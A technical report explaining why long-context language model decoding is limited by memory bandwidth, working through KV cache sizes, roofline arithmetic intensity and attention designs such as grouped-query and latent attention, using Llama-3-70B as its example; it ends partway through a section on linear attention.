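# Memory bandwidth as the limit on long-context language model decoding, and what it means for serving capacity

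## Tokens, weights, the KV cache and the memory of an AI chip

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs through the same model. Each run uses a very large set of numbers stored in memory beside the chip, and moving them to the chip's arithmetic units takes time. When the text is long, moving them usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed of the memory then determines serving capacity, which is how much text a given number of chips can produce and for how many people at once. Serving capacity matters to the companies that run the models and to outsiders who try to estimate what an AI laboratory can do with its hardware.

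Tokens are pieces of text, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and reports 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. This report uses Llama-3-70B, one of the models in that paper, as its example throughout because Meta published its dimensions, while the makers of the leading closed models do not publish theirs.

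The "70B" refers to roughly 70 billion weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every request. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, they take up 140 gigabytes. The weights belong to 80 layers, which the model applies one after another. A token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers, and each layer adjusts that vector. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward network works on every token separately and typically holds most of the weights (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

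Attention works with three further vectors, which the layer computes from each token's own vector by multiplying it with three weight matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself. Each product is a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The layer then adds up the values in those proportions:

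$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the token's query, $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all tokens so far, and $d$ is the length of one key. The layer does this in parallel in many "heads", each with its own query. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads per layer, each using vectors of 128 numbers.

### Why old keys and values stay in memory

A token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so later tokens cannot change its vector, keys or values at any layer. Serving software therefore computes each token's keys and values once and stores them in the KV (key-value) cache, rather than recomputing them for every new token. It does not need to keep old queries, because the model uses a token's query only when updating that token.

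According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the cache reduces the work of generating $n$ tokens from order $n^2$ to order $n$ in the feed-forward part, and from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$ in attention. However, the stored numbers occupy memory for as long as the request runs, and the chip has to fetch them again for every new token.

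A request with a 1,000-token prompt begins with a stage called prefill. The model processes all 1,000 tokens in parallel, and each layer writes 1,000 keys and 1,000 values per KV head into the cache. The output at the last position gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer.

Then decoding begins. The new token goes through the 80 layers alone. At each layer the model computes the token's query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, compares the query with all 1,001 stored keys, and mixes the 1,001 stored values. This step produces the second token of the answer, and the next step starts with 1,001 entries in the cache. The steps cannot run in parallel, because each needs the previous step's token.

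Every decoding step reads the whole cache, so the reading adds up faster than the cache grows. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put the total for $T$ decoding steps after a prompt of $S$ tokens at

$$TS + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

stored tokens read. For 200 steps after the 1,000-token prompt this comes to 219,900, though the cache never holds more than 1,200.

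### The size of the cache

The number of bytes in one request's cache follows from the dimensions of the model:

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. "KV heads" are the heads for which the model stores separate keys and values, and there can be fewer of them than query heads. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each stored pair, which leaves 8 KV heads. This sharing is called grouped-query attention (GQA). Some other models go further and use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token and layer.

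For Llama-3-70B with 16-bit numbers, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte for roughly four characters of English. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 41.9 gigabytes, which *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) rounds to 42. Li and colleagues give 40 GiB for what looks like the same case, but they count 128K as 131,072 tokens and use binary gigabytes. In decimal units their figure is 42.9 gigabytes. Such differences are common in the literature and harmless once the units are clear.

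All users share one 140-gigabyte set of weights, but each request has its own cache. At 42 gigabytes each, the caches of four requests of this length already take up more memory than the weights. Cache reads also add up over the course of a request. Li and colleagues calculate that a model with these dimensions, generating 32K tokens after a 128K prompt, produces roughly 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes of cache traffic for that single request (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

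### What counts as a long context

The context is everything the model has in view: the prompt, the earlier conversation and the answer so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context, measured in tokens. Early GPT-style models had windows of one or two thousand tokens, Llama 2 had 4,000 and Llama 3.1 has 128,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*.

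A model's window is only an upper limit on how much context people use. The best public evidence on actual use concerns coding agents, programs in which a model repeatedly calls tools such as a command line and reads the results until it has finished a task. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 357,000 model calls from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median, a call came with about 119,000 tokens of earlier context (roughly the length of a book) whose keys and values the provider had already stored, added 875 new tokens and produced 214 tokens of output, about a paragraph.

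Benchmark runs have much shorter contexts. *AgentServeSim* (2026) reports a median of 11,115 tokens for agents working on SWE-bench, a collection of isolated programming problems. The difference is probably because each benchmark problem starts with a new context, whereas developers tend to keep a session open and add to its context with each request. The next table converts these lengths into bytes.

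| Coding-agent use | Context in tokens | Cache at 327,680 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench runs, median (*AgentServeSim*) | 11,115 | 3.6 GB |
| SWE-bench runs, longest (*AgentServeSim*) | 52,724 | 17 GB |
| Claude Code, 25th percentile (Zhu and colleagues) | 59,949 | 20 GB |
| Codex, median (Zhu and colleagues) | 115,584 | 38 GB |
| Claude Code, median (Zhu and colleagues) | 126,180 | 41 GB |
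| Codex, 99th percentile (Zhu and colleagues) | 231,040 | 76 GB |
| Claude Code, 90th percentile (Zhu and colleagues) | 467,082 | 153 GB |
| Claude Code, 99th percentile (Zhu and colleagues) | 918,111 | 301 GB |

The last column shows what Llama-3-70B would store if it could handle all of these lengths, but its window ends at 128,000 tokens. The dimensions of the models behind Claude Code and Codex are not public, and their caches may be a good deal smaller per token. The traces also cover a narrow group of developers, the researchers themselves, doing their daily research work. Ordinary chats are probably much shorter. Still, "long context" for coding agents now means anything from tens of thousands of tokens to nearly a million, and lengths in the middle of that range are routine.

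### Memory, arithmetic and batches

At its simplest, an AI chip is a set of units for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's chips this way, and the description also works for Nvidia's. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds the weights and the KV cache. Three numbers matter here: how many bytes the HBM holds, how many bytes per second can move between it and the arithmetic units (the memory bandwidth), and how many operations per second those units can perform at their peak. An operation is one addition or one multiplication.

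For the H100 SXM, a widely used chip, NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The last figure applies only to matrices in which a regular pattern of entries is zero, so that the chip can skip them. Language models mostly do not use such matrices, so How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* halves the figure to about 989 trillion. It adds that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of that in practice.

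A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits and one byte at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the same HBM therefore holds twice as many weights, and the same bandwidth delivers twice as many per second. The H100's peak arithmetic rate also doubles.

Llama-3-70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is too much for one H100. Operators split such a model over several chips that work on each step together. To a first approximation, the chips' memory, bandwidth and arithmetic throughput add up. Eight H100s have a combined bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second and can read the weights in about 5.2 milliseconds.

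If those eight chips are serving one request, that reading yields one token. But every request uses the same weights, so the chips can fetch a block of weights once and use it for the newest token of each of 32 requests before moving on to the next block. One pass over the weights then yields 32 tokens. This is called batching, and the number of requests that share a step is the batch size. Requests start and finish at different times, so modern serving software updates the batch at every decoding step instead of waiting for a whole group to finish. Batching spreads only the weight reads across requests. Each request has its own cache, except for any text it shares with others, and the chips must read all 32 caches.

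### The roofline rule

A chip can fetch the next numbers while it is still calculating with the last ones. If the two activities overlap perfectly, the slower one alone determines how long a piece of work takes:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

This is the roofline rule. Work is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is larger. Real overlap is imperfect, but even with no overlap the time is the sum of the two terms, which is at most twice the larger one.

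The arithmetic intensity of a piece of work is the number of operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it reads or writes. A chip's ridge point is the intensity at which arithmetic and memory transfers take equal time, and it equals the chip's peak rate divided by its memory bandwidth (the textbook calls it "peak arithmetic intensity", and Berkeley Lab calls it "machine balance"). With 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. Faster arithmetic would not speed up work with a lower intensity than that.

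For example, the matrix that produces the queries in one layer of Llama-3-70B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights, which occupy 134 megabytes. An H100 takes 40 microseconds to read it. Applying it to a single token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 134 million operations, which the chip can do in 0.14 microseconds. The intensity is 1 operation per byte, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. With 32 tokens, the arithmetic takes 4.3 microseconds, but the step still takes about 40. The two times are equal at about 295 tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 136 microseconds and the memory traffic only 50, including the time to move 33 megabytes for the tokens' own vectors.

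The rule is the same whether those tokens come from one request or many. A prefill of 1,000 tokens puts all of them through the matrix together and is well above the ridge point, whereas a decoding step processes only one token per request and needs a batch of about 300 requests to reach it. At 8 bits, the H100's ridge point doubles to about 590 operations per byte, but each byte now holds a whole weight and supports twice as many operations, so the required number of tokens stays the same.

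## Why prefill is limited by arithmetic and long-context decoding by memory traffic

In a decoding step with about 300 requests, multiplication by the weight matrices reaches the H100's ridge point. But each layer also compares each request's query with the keys stored in that request's cache and adds up the stored values. This work uses no weights, and the other requests in the batch usually can't reuse the bytes read from that cache. The batch size and context lengths determine how much of each kind of work the step contains, and therefore whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits it.

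### Counting one decoding step

The count uses nine quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Llama-3-70B, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | weights in the model | 70 billion |
| $L$ | layers | 80 |
| $n_q$ | query heads per layer | 64 |
| $n_{kv}$ | KV heads per layer | 8 |
| $d_h$ | numbers in one head's key or value | 128 |
| $w_p$ | bytes per weight | 2 |
| $w_{kv}$ | bytes per number in the cache | 2 |
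| $b$ | batch size | varies |
| $s$ | context length in tokens | varies |

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes $2P$ operations. In attention, multiplying a query with one stored key takes about $2d_h$ operations, and adding the matching value to the output takes another $2d_h$. Every query head in every layer does this for every token of context. For $b$ requests, the step therefore takes

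$$\text{operations} = b\,(2P + 4 L n_q d_h s)$$

Singh, whose notation this is, leaves out the softmax function, which would add about 0.6% to the attention part.

In Llama-3-70B, the weights account for 140 billion operations per request and attention for 2.6 million per token of context. The two are equal at about 53,000 tokens of context. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes 336 billion operations, more than twice as many as the weights.

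On the memory side, the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch and each request's cache once:

$$\text{bytes} = P w_p + 2\,b L n_{kv} d_h s\, w_{kv}$$

The factor of 2 again covers keys and values. The formula omits the new key and value that each request writes and the vectors that pass between layers, all of which are tiny at long context. Singh puts the vectors at no more than 0.26 megabytes per request, in a step that reads 182 gigabytes. Both formulas assume that all requests have the same context length. If the lengths differ, $b \times s$ becomes the total number of tokens in all the caches.

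Dividing the operations by the bytes gives the arithmetic intensity of the step:

$$I(s,b) = \frac{b\,(2P + 4 L n_q d_h s)}{P w_p + 2\,b L n_{kv} d_h s\, w_{kv}}$$

To decode one token for each of eight 128,000-token requests, eight H100s read 140 gigabytes of weights and 336 gigabytes of cache, which takes 17.7 milliseconds at full bandwidth. The 3.8 trillion operations take 0.48 milliseconds at the peak rate, so the arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time. The intensity is 8 operations per byte, well below the ridge point of 295, above which arithmetic would be the limit.

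### Why a larger batch stops helping

When contexts are very short, the terms with $s$ disappear and the intensity becomes

$$I \to \frac{2b}{w_p}$$

With 16-bit weights this is simply the batch size.

When contexts are very long, the terms with $s$ outgrow everything else:

$$I \to \frac{4 b L n_q d_h s}{2 b L n_{kv} d_h s\, w_{kv}} = \frac{2g}{w_{kv}}, \qquad g = \frac{n_q}{n_{kv}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of query heads that share one KV head. Batch size and context length appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel out. Llama-3-70B has a $g$ of 8, which gives 8 operations per byte.

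Requests in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own cache. Adding a 33rd request to a batch of 32 means the chip does more arithmetic with each weight it reads, but it must also read the new request's keys and values. In each decoding step, each cached number is used for one multiplication and one addition for each of the eight query heads in its group. Adding requests therefore increases how many cached numbers the chip must read, but not how much arithmetic it does with each one.

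Other derivations give consistent results. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) finds that, at 16 bits, the intensity is about 1 for conventional attention, in which every query head has its own keys and values, and about $g$ for grouped-query attention. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), which describes a model designed for low-cost decoding, treats the intensity as a property of the attention design that doesn't depend on batch size or context length.

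Real steps lie between the two limits. For Llama-3-70B at 16 bits, the formula gives these intensities, in operations per byte:

| Batch size | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 30 | 22 | 10.3 |
| 256 | 163 | 43 | 11.2 |
| Unlimited | 435 | 51 | 11.3 |

At a batch size of 8 the two limits coincide, so context length doesn't affect arithmetic intensity. A longer context raises the intensity for smaller batches and lowers it for larger ones. Since operators who care about throughput use batches well above 8, longer contexts usually reduce utilization of the arithmetic units.

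The bottom row shows the limit for very large batches, where weight reads add almost nothing to each request's memory traffic. At 128,000 tokens, each request still needs 476 billion operations and 41.9 gigabytes of cache reads. That is 11.3 operations per byte, the highest ratio any batch size can reach, and at that ratio an H100 would use less than 4% of its peak arithmetic rate. Newer chips have the same limitation, since Singh's figures put the ridge point at 281 operations per byte for Nvidia's B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X.

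Singh gives an intensity of 8.0 to 11.3 for any batch size at this context length. The upper end is right, but the lower end holds only for batch sizes of 8 or more. Singh's worked example for a single request has an intensity of 2.6, as in the table.

The bottom row also shows that decoding can become compute-bound only at short contexts. The ceiling for this model is $8 + 427{,}000/s$, which falls below 295 at about 1,500 tokens. Beyond that length, decoding Llama-3-70B on an H100 is memory-bound at every batch size. At 1,000 tokens it can become compute-bound, but only with a batch of about 900 or more.

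Throughput levels off for the same reason. Going from 32 to 64 requests, with 128,000 tokens of context each, doubles the tokens generated per step but also raises memory traffic per step from 1,482 to 2,824 gigabytes. If bandwidth is the limit, the chips produce only about 5% more tokens per second.

### The crossover context length

At some context length, a decoding step reads as many bytes of KV cache as of weights. Setting the two terms of the byte count equal gives this crossover:

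$$s^*(b) = \frac{P w_p}{2\,b L n_{kv} d_h w_{kv}}$$

For a single request to Llama-3-70B this is 140 gigabytes divided by 327,680 bytes per token, or about 427,000 tokens. Since $b$ is in the denominator, doubling the batch halves the crossover. Singh calculates these values for three models of the Llama 3 family, with 16-bit weights and caches:

| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 8 | Batch 32 | Batch 128 | Batch 256 |
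|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 122,500 | 15,300 | 3,800 | 957 | 479 |
| Llama-3-70B | 427,200 | 53,400 | 13,400 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1,570,000 | 196,200 | 49,000 | 12,300 | 6,100 |

Larger models cross over later because their weights grow faster than their caches. The 405B model has almost six times as many weights as the 70B model, but its cache is only about 1.6 times as large per token. Storing the weights at 8 bits and leaving the cache at 16 bits would halve every number in the table.

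The cache accounts for $s/(s+s^*)$ of the memory traffic. For Llama-3-70B with a full window of 128,000 tokens, that is 23% for a single user and 91% for a batch of 32 users, each with a full window. At the same batch size, the share would be 90% for contexts of about 119,000 tokens, the median in the coding-agent calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The SWE-bench runs, with a median of about 11,000 tokens, would be slightly below the crossover $s^*$ at a batch size of 32 and far above it at 256.

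With 32 requests, Llama-3-70B decoding is memory-bound both below and above the crossover at 13,400 tokens. Below it, reading the weights takes most of the time, so a larger batch or smaller weights help most. Above it, reading the cache takes most of the time, so a smaller cache helps more.

### Prefill

Prefill is on the arithmetic-limited side of the ridge point because the chip uses each block of weights for many tokens of one request. It can also use each key and value for the queries of all later tokens in the prompt, whereas each decoding step uses them for only one new token.

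The first token of a prompt attends to one token, the second to two, and so on. Adding this up for a prompt of $s_0$ tokens gives

$$\text{operations} = 2 P s_0 + 2 L n_q d_h\, s_0 (s_0 + 1)$$

The weight part grows in proportion to the prompt, the attention part with its square. At minimum, the chip reads the weights once and writes the new cache once:

$$\text{bytes} \geq P w_p + 2 L n_{kv} d_h\, s_0\, w_{kv}$$

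For short prompts, the weights account for most of the arithmetic and the memory traffic, so the intensity is close to $2s_0/w_p$. With 16-bit weights, this equals the number of tokens in the prompt. A prompt of fewer than about 300 tokens is therefore memory-bound if the chip processes it alone.

Prefilling a 128,000-token prompt takes 39,400 trillion operations, 55% of them in attention. Doubling the prompt length would require about 3.1 times as many operations. The minimum memory traffic is 182 gigabytes, so the intensity could in theory exceed 200,000 operations per byte. Actual software reads more than the minimum. If it splits the prompt into 64 pieces of 2,000 tokens, for example, it has to read the weights and the growing cache again for each piece. That adds up to about 10 terabytes of traffic, and the intensity is still around 3,800 operations per byte.

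Singh calculates that this prefill takes 56.9 seconds on one H100, or roughly 7 seconds on eight, assuming the chips reach 70% of their peak arithmetic rate. Each prompt token therefore takes an average of 0.44 milliseconds of chip time. To decode one token at the end of the same context, an H100 needs at least 12.5 milliseconds just to read the cache, not counting the weights. The decoded token needs only about 1.5 times as many operations as the average prompt token, but it occupies the chip for 28 times as long.

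Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds the same split for a very different system, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With 100 users, prefill takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of memory traffic, according to Epoch AI's formulas. Decoding the answers takes about 920 milliseconds of memory traffic and at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic. These are theoretical times at the hardware's peak rates.

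### Adding a few tokens to a long context

In agent work, most prefill adds a tool result or a user's reply to a context whose keys and values are already stored. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) finds that, in three sets of agent traces, 94–97% of the tokens in a turn's prompt were already cached.

If $m$ new tokens follow $n$ stored ones, the operations are

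$$2Pm + 2 L n_q d_h\, m\,(2n + m + 1)$$

and the chip has to read the weights and all $n$ stored tokens however small $m$ is. With $m = 1$ this is practically a decoding step, and with $n = 0$ it is an ordinary prefill. The intensity grows roughly in proportion to $m$, so a very short addition is memory-bound even though it counts as prefill.

The weight matrices again need about 295 new tokens to reach the H100's ridge point. Attention over a long stored context needs only about 37 in Llama-3-70B, because each stored number is used by eight query heads for every new token. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for attention in *FlashInfer*, which describes a software library for attention. They find that arithmetic intensity grows with the number of new tokens times $g$ and that batching does not change it.

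How often this exception matters depends on how much people and tools add at a time. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) uses coding-agent traces from 43 developers, keeping only the calls that fit into a 128K window. The median call has a context of 66,700 tokens and adds 1,100 new ones. Processing these new tokens with Llama-3-70B has an intensity of about 2,100, counting both weights and attention, which is seven times the ridge point. A request processed alone with the same context falls below the ridge point if it adds fewer than about 150 tokens. A 20-token reply such as "yes, go ahead, but keep the old tests" has an intensity of about 39, and processing it takes about as long as decoding a single token. The typical addition in coding work is therefore compute-bound, and the exception mainly applies to brief replies and small tool results.

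In *Not All Prefills Are Equal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 and measured how much a prefill slows down 200 other requests that are decoding on the same chip. A full prefill made each decoding step 48% slower, while adding to a stored context made it only about 2% slower. With four prefills at a time, the figures were 57% and 21%. The paper describes both kinds of prefill as processing 1,024 tokens. If all 1,024 had been new in both cases, the prefill with a stored context would have needed more arithmetic, so most of its tokens were presumably in the cache already. The result is evidence that a stored context saves a lot of work, but it doesn't show whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits the work that remains.

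### Earlier derivations

The core of the argument dates from 2019, when contexts were short. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated how many memory accesses decoding needs per arithmetic operation. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio is

$$\frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of a token's vector and $b$ the batch size. This is the inverse of arithmetic intensity, so a high value is bad. A larger batch shrinks $1/b$, which comes from the weights, but does nothing about $n/d$, which comes from the keys and values. For processing all positions in parallel, Shazeer found $1/k + 1/(bn)$, where $k$ is the length of one head's key, and this stays small. The decoding formula assumes that $n$ is at most $d$. For longer contexts attention takes over the arithmetic as well, and the ratio levels off instead of growing forever, in line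 with the fixed limit of $2g/w_{kv}$.

Shazeer also tested this explanation on a small translation model. On an eight-core Google TPUv2, the model took 1.7 microseconds per token to process its input in parallel and 46 to decode. Shazeer then let all eight query heads share a single set of keys and values, and enlarged the feed-forward network to keep the number of weights the same. Decoding time fell to 3.8 microseconds per token, while training time hardly changed (from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token). Because both models did about the same amount of arithmetic, the smaller keys and values are the obvious explanation for the speed-up.

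In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to models with hundreds of billions of weights, spread over many chips. They compared a "compute time" with a "memory time" for weights and cache, which is the roofline rule applied to a whole model. For a model with more than 500 billion weights and conventional attention, they calculated that 512 requests with only 2,048 tokens each would need a 3-terabyte cache, three times the size of the weights. They left the arithmetic of attention out of their estimate because it is usually small. This was reasonable at 2,048 tokens, where attention would add about 4% to the arithmetic in Llama-3-70B, but at 128,000 tokens attention accounts for most of the arithmetic.

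Pope and colleagues measured Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM in batches of 512 and found that prefill reached 76% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, while decoding reached 33%. This supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about the cache than it seems. PaLM's query heads all share one set of keys and values, so its cache is small at this length, and Pope and colleagues attribute prefill's advantage at this batch size to a better way of dividing the work among chips.

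Dwarkesh's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a set of study cards for a podcast lecture by Pope, still uses the same two times, compute time and memory time. To reflect how models have developed since, the compute time now includes only the weights that a token uses, while the memory time includes all of them.

### What the derivation assumes

That change matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of their feed-forward weights. In a large batch, different tokens need different parts, so the chip reads nearly all the weights but does arithmetic with only a fraction of them for each token. The count for Llama-3-70B assumes that every token uses every weight. For a mixture-of-experts model, the short-context intensity is divided by the ratio of total to active weights, and the batch and the prompt must both be larger by that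 ratio to reach the ridge point. This is why prefill for a single 8,000-token prompt is close to balanced in Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, with 1 millisecond of arithmetic and 0.9 milliseconds of memory traffic. The long-context limit doesn't change, because it depends only on attention.

The roofline rule also assumes that arithmetic and memory transfers overlap perfectly. This hardly matters at long context, because the arithmetic is so brief that adding it to the reading time would lengthen the step by less than 4%. It matters more near the ridge point. In the example with 900 requests of 1,000 tokens, the whole step has an intensity of 295, but the weight matrices alone are compute-bound and attention alone is memory-bound. If the software runs one after the other, as it often does, the step takes about 65% longer than under perfect overlap. The few cases in which decoding could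 become compute-bound are therefore harder to reach than the rule predicts.

The byte count includes one full read of each request's cache per step. Good attention software reads each cache only once, and any additional reads would make decoding even more memory-bound. Requests that begin with the same text can need fewer reads, because software such as FlashInfer can read the shared part of their caches once for several requests. Batching then helps with that part, as it does with the weights.

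Two more assumptions about the model's design are that it uses dense attention, in which each new token attends to everything before it, and that it stores separate keys and values for each head or group of heads. A model that reads only selected tokens moves fewer bytes per step, so its crossover comes later. Multi-head latent attention does not store separate keys and values, and *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) puts the method's ideal attention intensity at about 15 times that of a comparable grouped design, close to the ridge point of an H100.

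## How attention design and cache compression change the bytes read per token

Llama-3-70B stores 327,680 bytes for each token of context and reads all of them at every decoding step. Newer open models store much less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by DeepSeek, gives 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the context. Developers shrink the cache by storing fewer numbers per token, letting fewer layers keep a growing cache, and using fewer bits per number. They can also keep the whole cache and read only part of it. The methods differ in how much arithmetic they add and how much they reduce quality. Multi-head latent attention can add enough arithmetic that it, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit.

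### Grouped-query and latent attention

If each of Llama-3-70B's 64 query heads had its own keys and values, the model would store 2.6 megabytes per token. GQA cuts that to an eighth without changing the amount of arithmetic, but the eight query heads in a group can no longer keep different information about the same token. Meta evidently accepts that loss, since all three Llama 3 models that Singh lists have eight KV heads.

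*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes two models by the Chinese developer Moonshot in which MLA stores a single vector of 576 numbers per token and layer. Of these, 512 form a "latent" vector, from which the model can compute every head's keys and values. The other 64 are an extra key that all heads share and that usually carries the token's position.

Computing all those keys and values again at every step would be very expensive. In a layer with 64 heads of 128 numbers each, it would take about 17 million operations per stored token. The software avoids this by changing the order of the multiplications. Let $c_j$ be the latent vector of token $j$, $r_j$ its shared extra key, and $W^K_h$ and $W^V_h$ the matrices that turn a latent vector into the key and value of head $h$. The query of that head has two parts, $q_h$ and $p_h$. Leaving out the scaling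 factor, the score is

$$q_h^\top (W^K_h c_j) + p_h^\top r_j = (W^{K\top}_h q_h)^\top c_j + p_h^\top r_j$$

and the output, with attention shares $a_{h,j}$, is

$$\sum_j a_{h,j}\,(W^V_h c_j) = W^V_h \sum_j a_{h,j}\,c_j$$

On the right-hand sides, the chip applies each matrix once per step instead of once per stored token, and works directly on the stored vectors between these multiplications. Engineers call this absorbing the projections. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek uses the absorbed form for decoding and computes separate keys and values for training and prefill, where many queries can share the work of computing them.

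Each head now performs 576 multiplications and additions per stored token for the score and 512 for the output. All $H$ heads use the same 576 numbers, so with $w$ bytes per number the intensity of attention is

$$I = \frac{2H(576+512)}{576\,w}$$

With 64 heads, MLA does 121 operations per byte read at 16 bits and 242 at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure is 15 times that of Llama-3-70B, which also has 64 heads and does 8 operations per byte. Per layer, MLA reads 3.6 times fewer bytes than Llama-3-70B but does 4.25 times as much arithmetic.

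The evidence on quality comes mainly from *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. In the team's training runs, a model with plain MLA scored lower than a GQA model with eight KV heads, with 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 33.5 against 38.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. The MLA scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7 when the team changed the training method to adjust each head's matrices separately. *GLM-5* describes this as matching GQA, which slightly overstates the result, because MLA still trails by one to three points on three of the four tests and leads slightly on the other. The improvement suggests that part of MLA's apparent loss in quality depends on the training method.

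### When arithmetic becomes the limit

Nvidia's GB200 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 8 terabytes per second, so its 8-bit ridge point is about 625 operations per byte. MLA with 64 heads and an 8-bit cache has an intensity of 242 operations per byte. It is still memory-bound, but the ridge point is only 2.6 times higher. Llama-3-70B's attention with an 8-bit cache has an intensity of 16, and the ridge point is 39 times higher.

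Speculative decoding can close the remaining gap. It drafts several tokens quickly, and the main model checks them in one pass, so each stored vector serves all their queries. With two tokens per pass the intensity is 484, and with three it is 725, which is above the ridge point. Passes of this length are common. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drafts up to five tokens at a time, and *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1*, from the serving software project vLLM, reports tests of another model with three drafted tokens.

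The ridge point also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. If the software stores the cache at 8 bits but multiplies at 16, the GB200's peak rate halves, which halves its ridge point to about 312. Two tokens per pass are then enough to reach it.

These figures cover attention only, and a decoding step also has to read the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, lists MLA with 61 layers and 64 heads. At 128,000 tokens of context, each new token takes 1.09 trillion operations for attention and 64 billion for the weights, and the 8-bit cache of one request is 4.5 gigabytes. With 8-bit weights, the whole step reaches the GB200's ridge point at a batch size of about 970 with three tokens per pass, or about 350 with four. Below those batch sizes, attention can be compute-bound while the step as a whole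 is still memory-bound, because reading the weights takes so much time.

With MLA, an 8-bit cache can make decode attention compute-bound even without drafted tokens. DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads, so an 8-bit cache gives its attention an intensity of 484 operations per byte, above the ridge point of 295 for an H100 that multiplies at 16 bits. Singh's statement that "No realistic storage precision makes decode compute bound" therefore does not hold for MLA, although DeepSeek-V2 is in Singh's own list of models. The statement is correct for the case in the derivation, grouped-query attention with eight query heads per KV head, where even a 2-bit cache gives only 64 operations per byte.

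Model developers already choose the number of attention heads with this in mind. *GLM-5* lists the amount of arithmetic MLA needs in decoding as a disadvantage, and says DeepSeek chose the number of heads in DeepSeek-V3 to suit the roofline of Nvidia's H800. The GLM team wanted a model for other chips too, so it cut the number of heads by a third and made each head larger. This kept the number of weights and the training arithmetic the same but reduced the arithmetic for attention in decoding by a third.

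### Sliding windows and linear attention

GQA and MLA shrink the cache by a fixed factor, but it still grows with every token. In sliding-window attention, a layer keeps only the most recent tokens, for example the last 128 or 4,096. Once the window is full, the bytes the layer stores and reads stop growing, as does its arithmetic. Information from further back can reach the new token only indirectly, through other layers.

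Linear attention replaces the cache with a matrix of fixed size, called the state. A widely used version is Gated DeltaNet, which *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, writes as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

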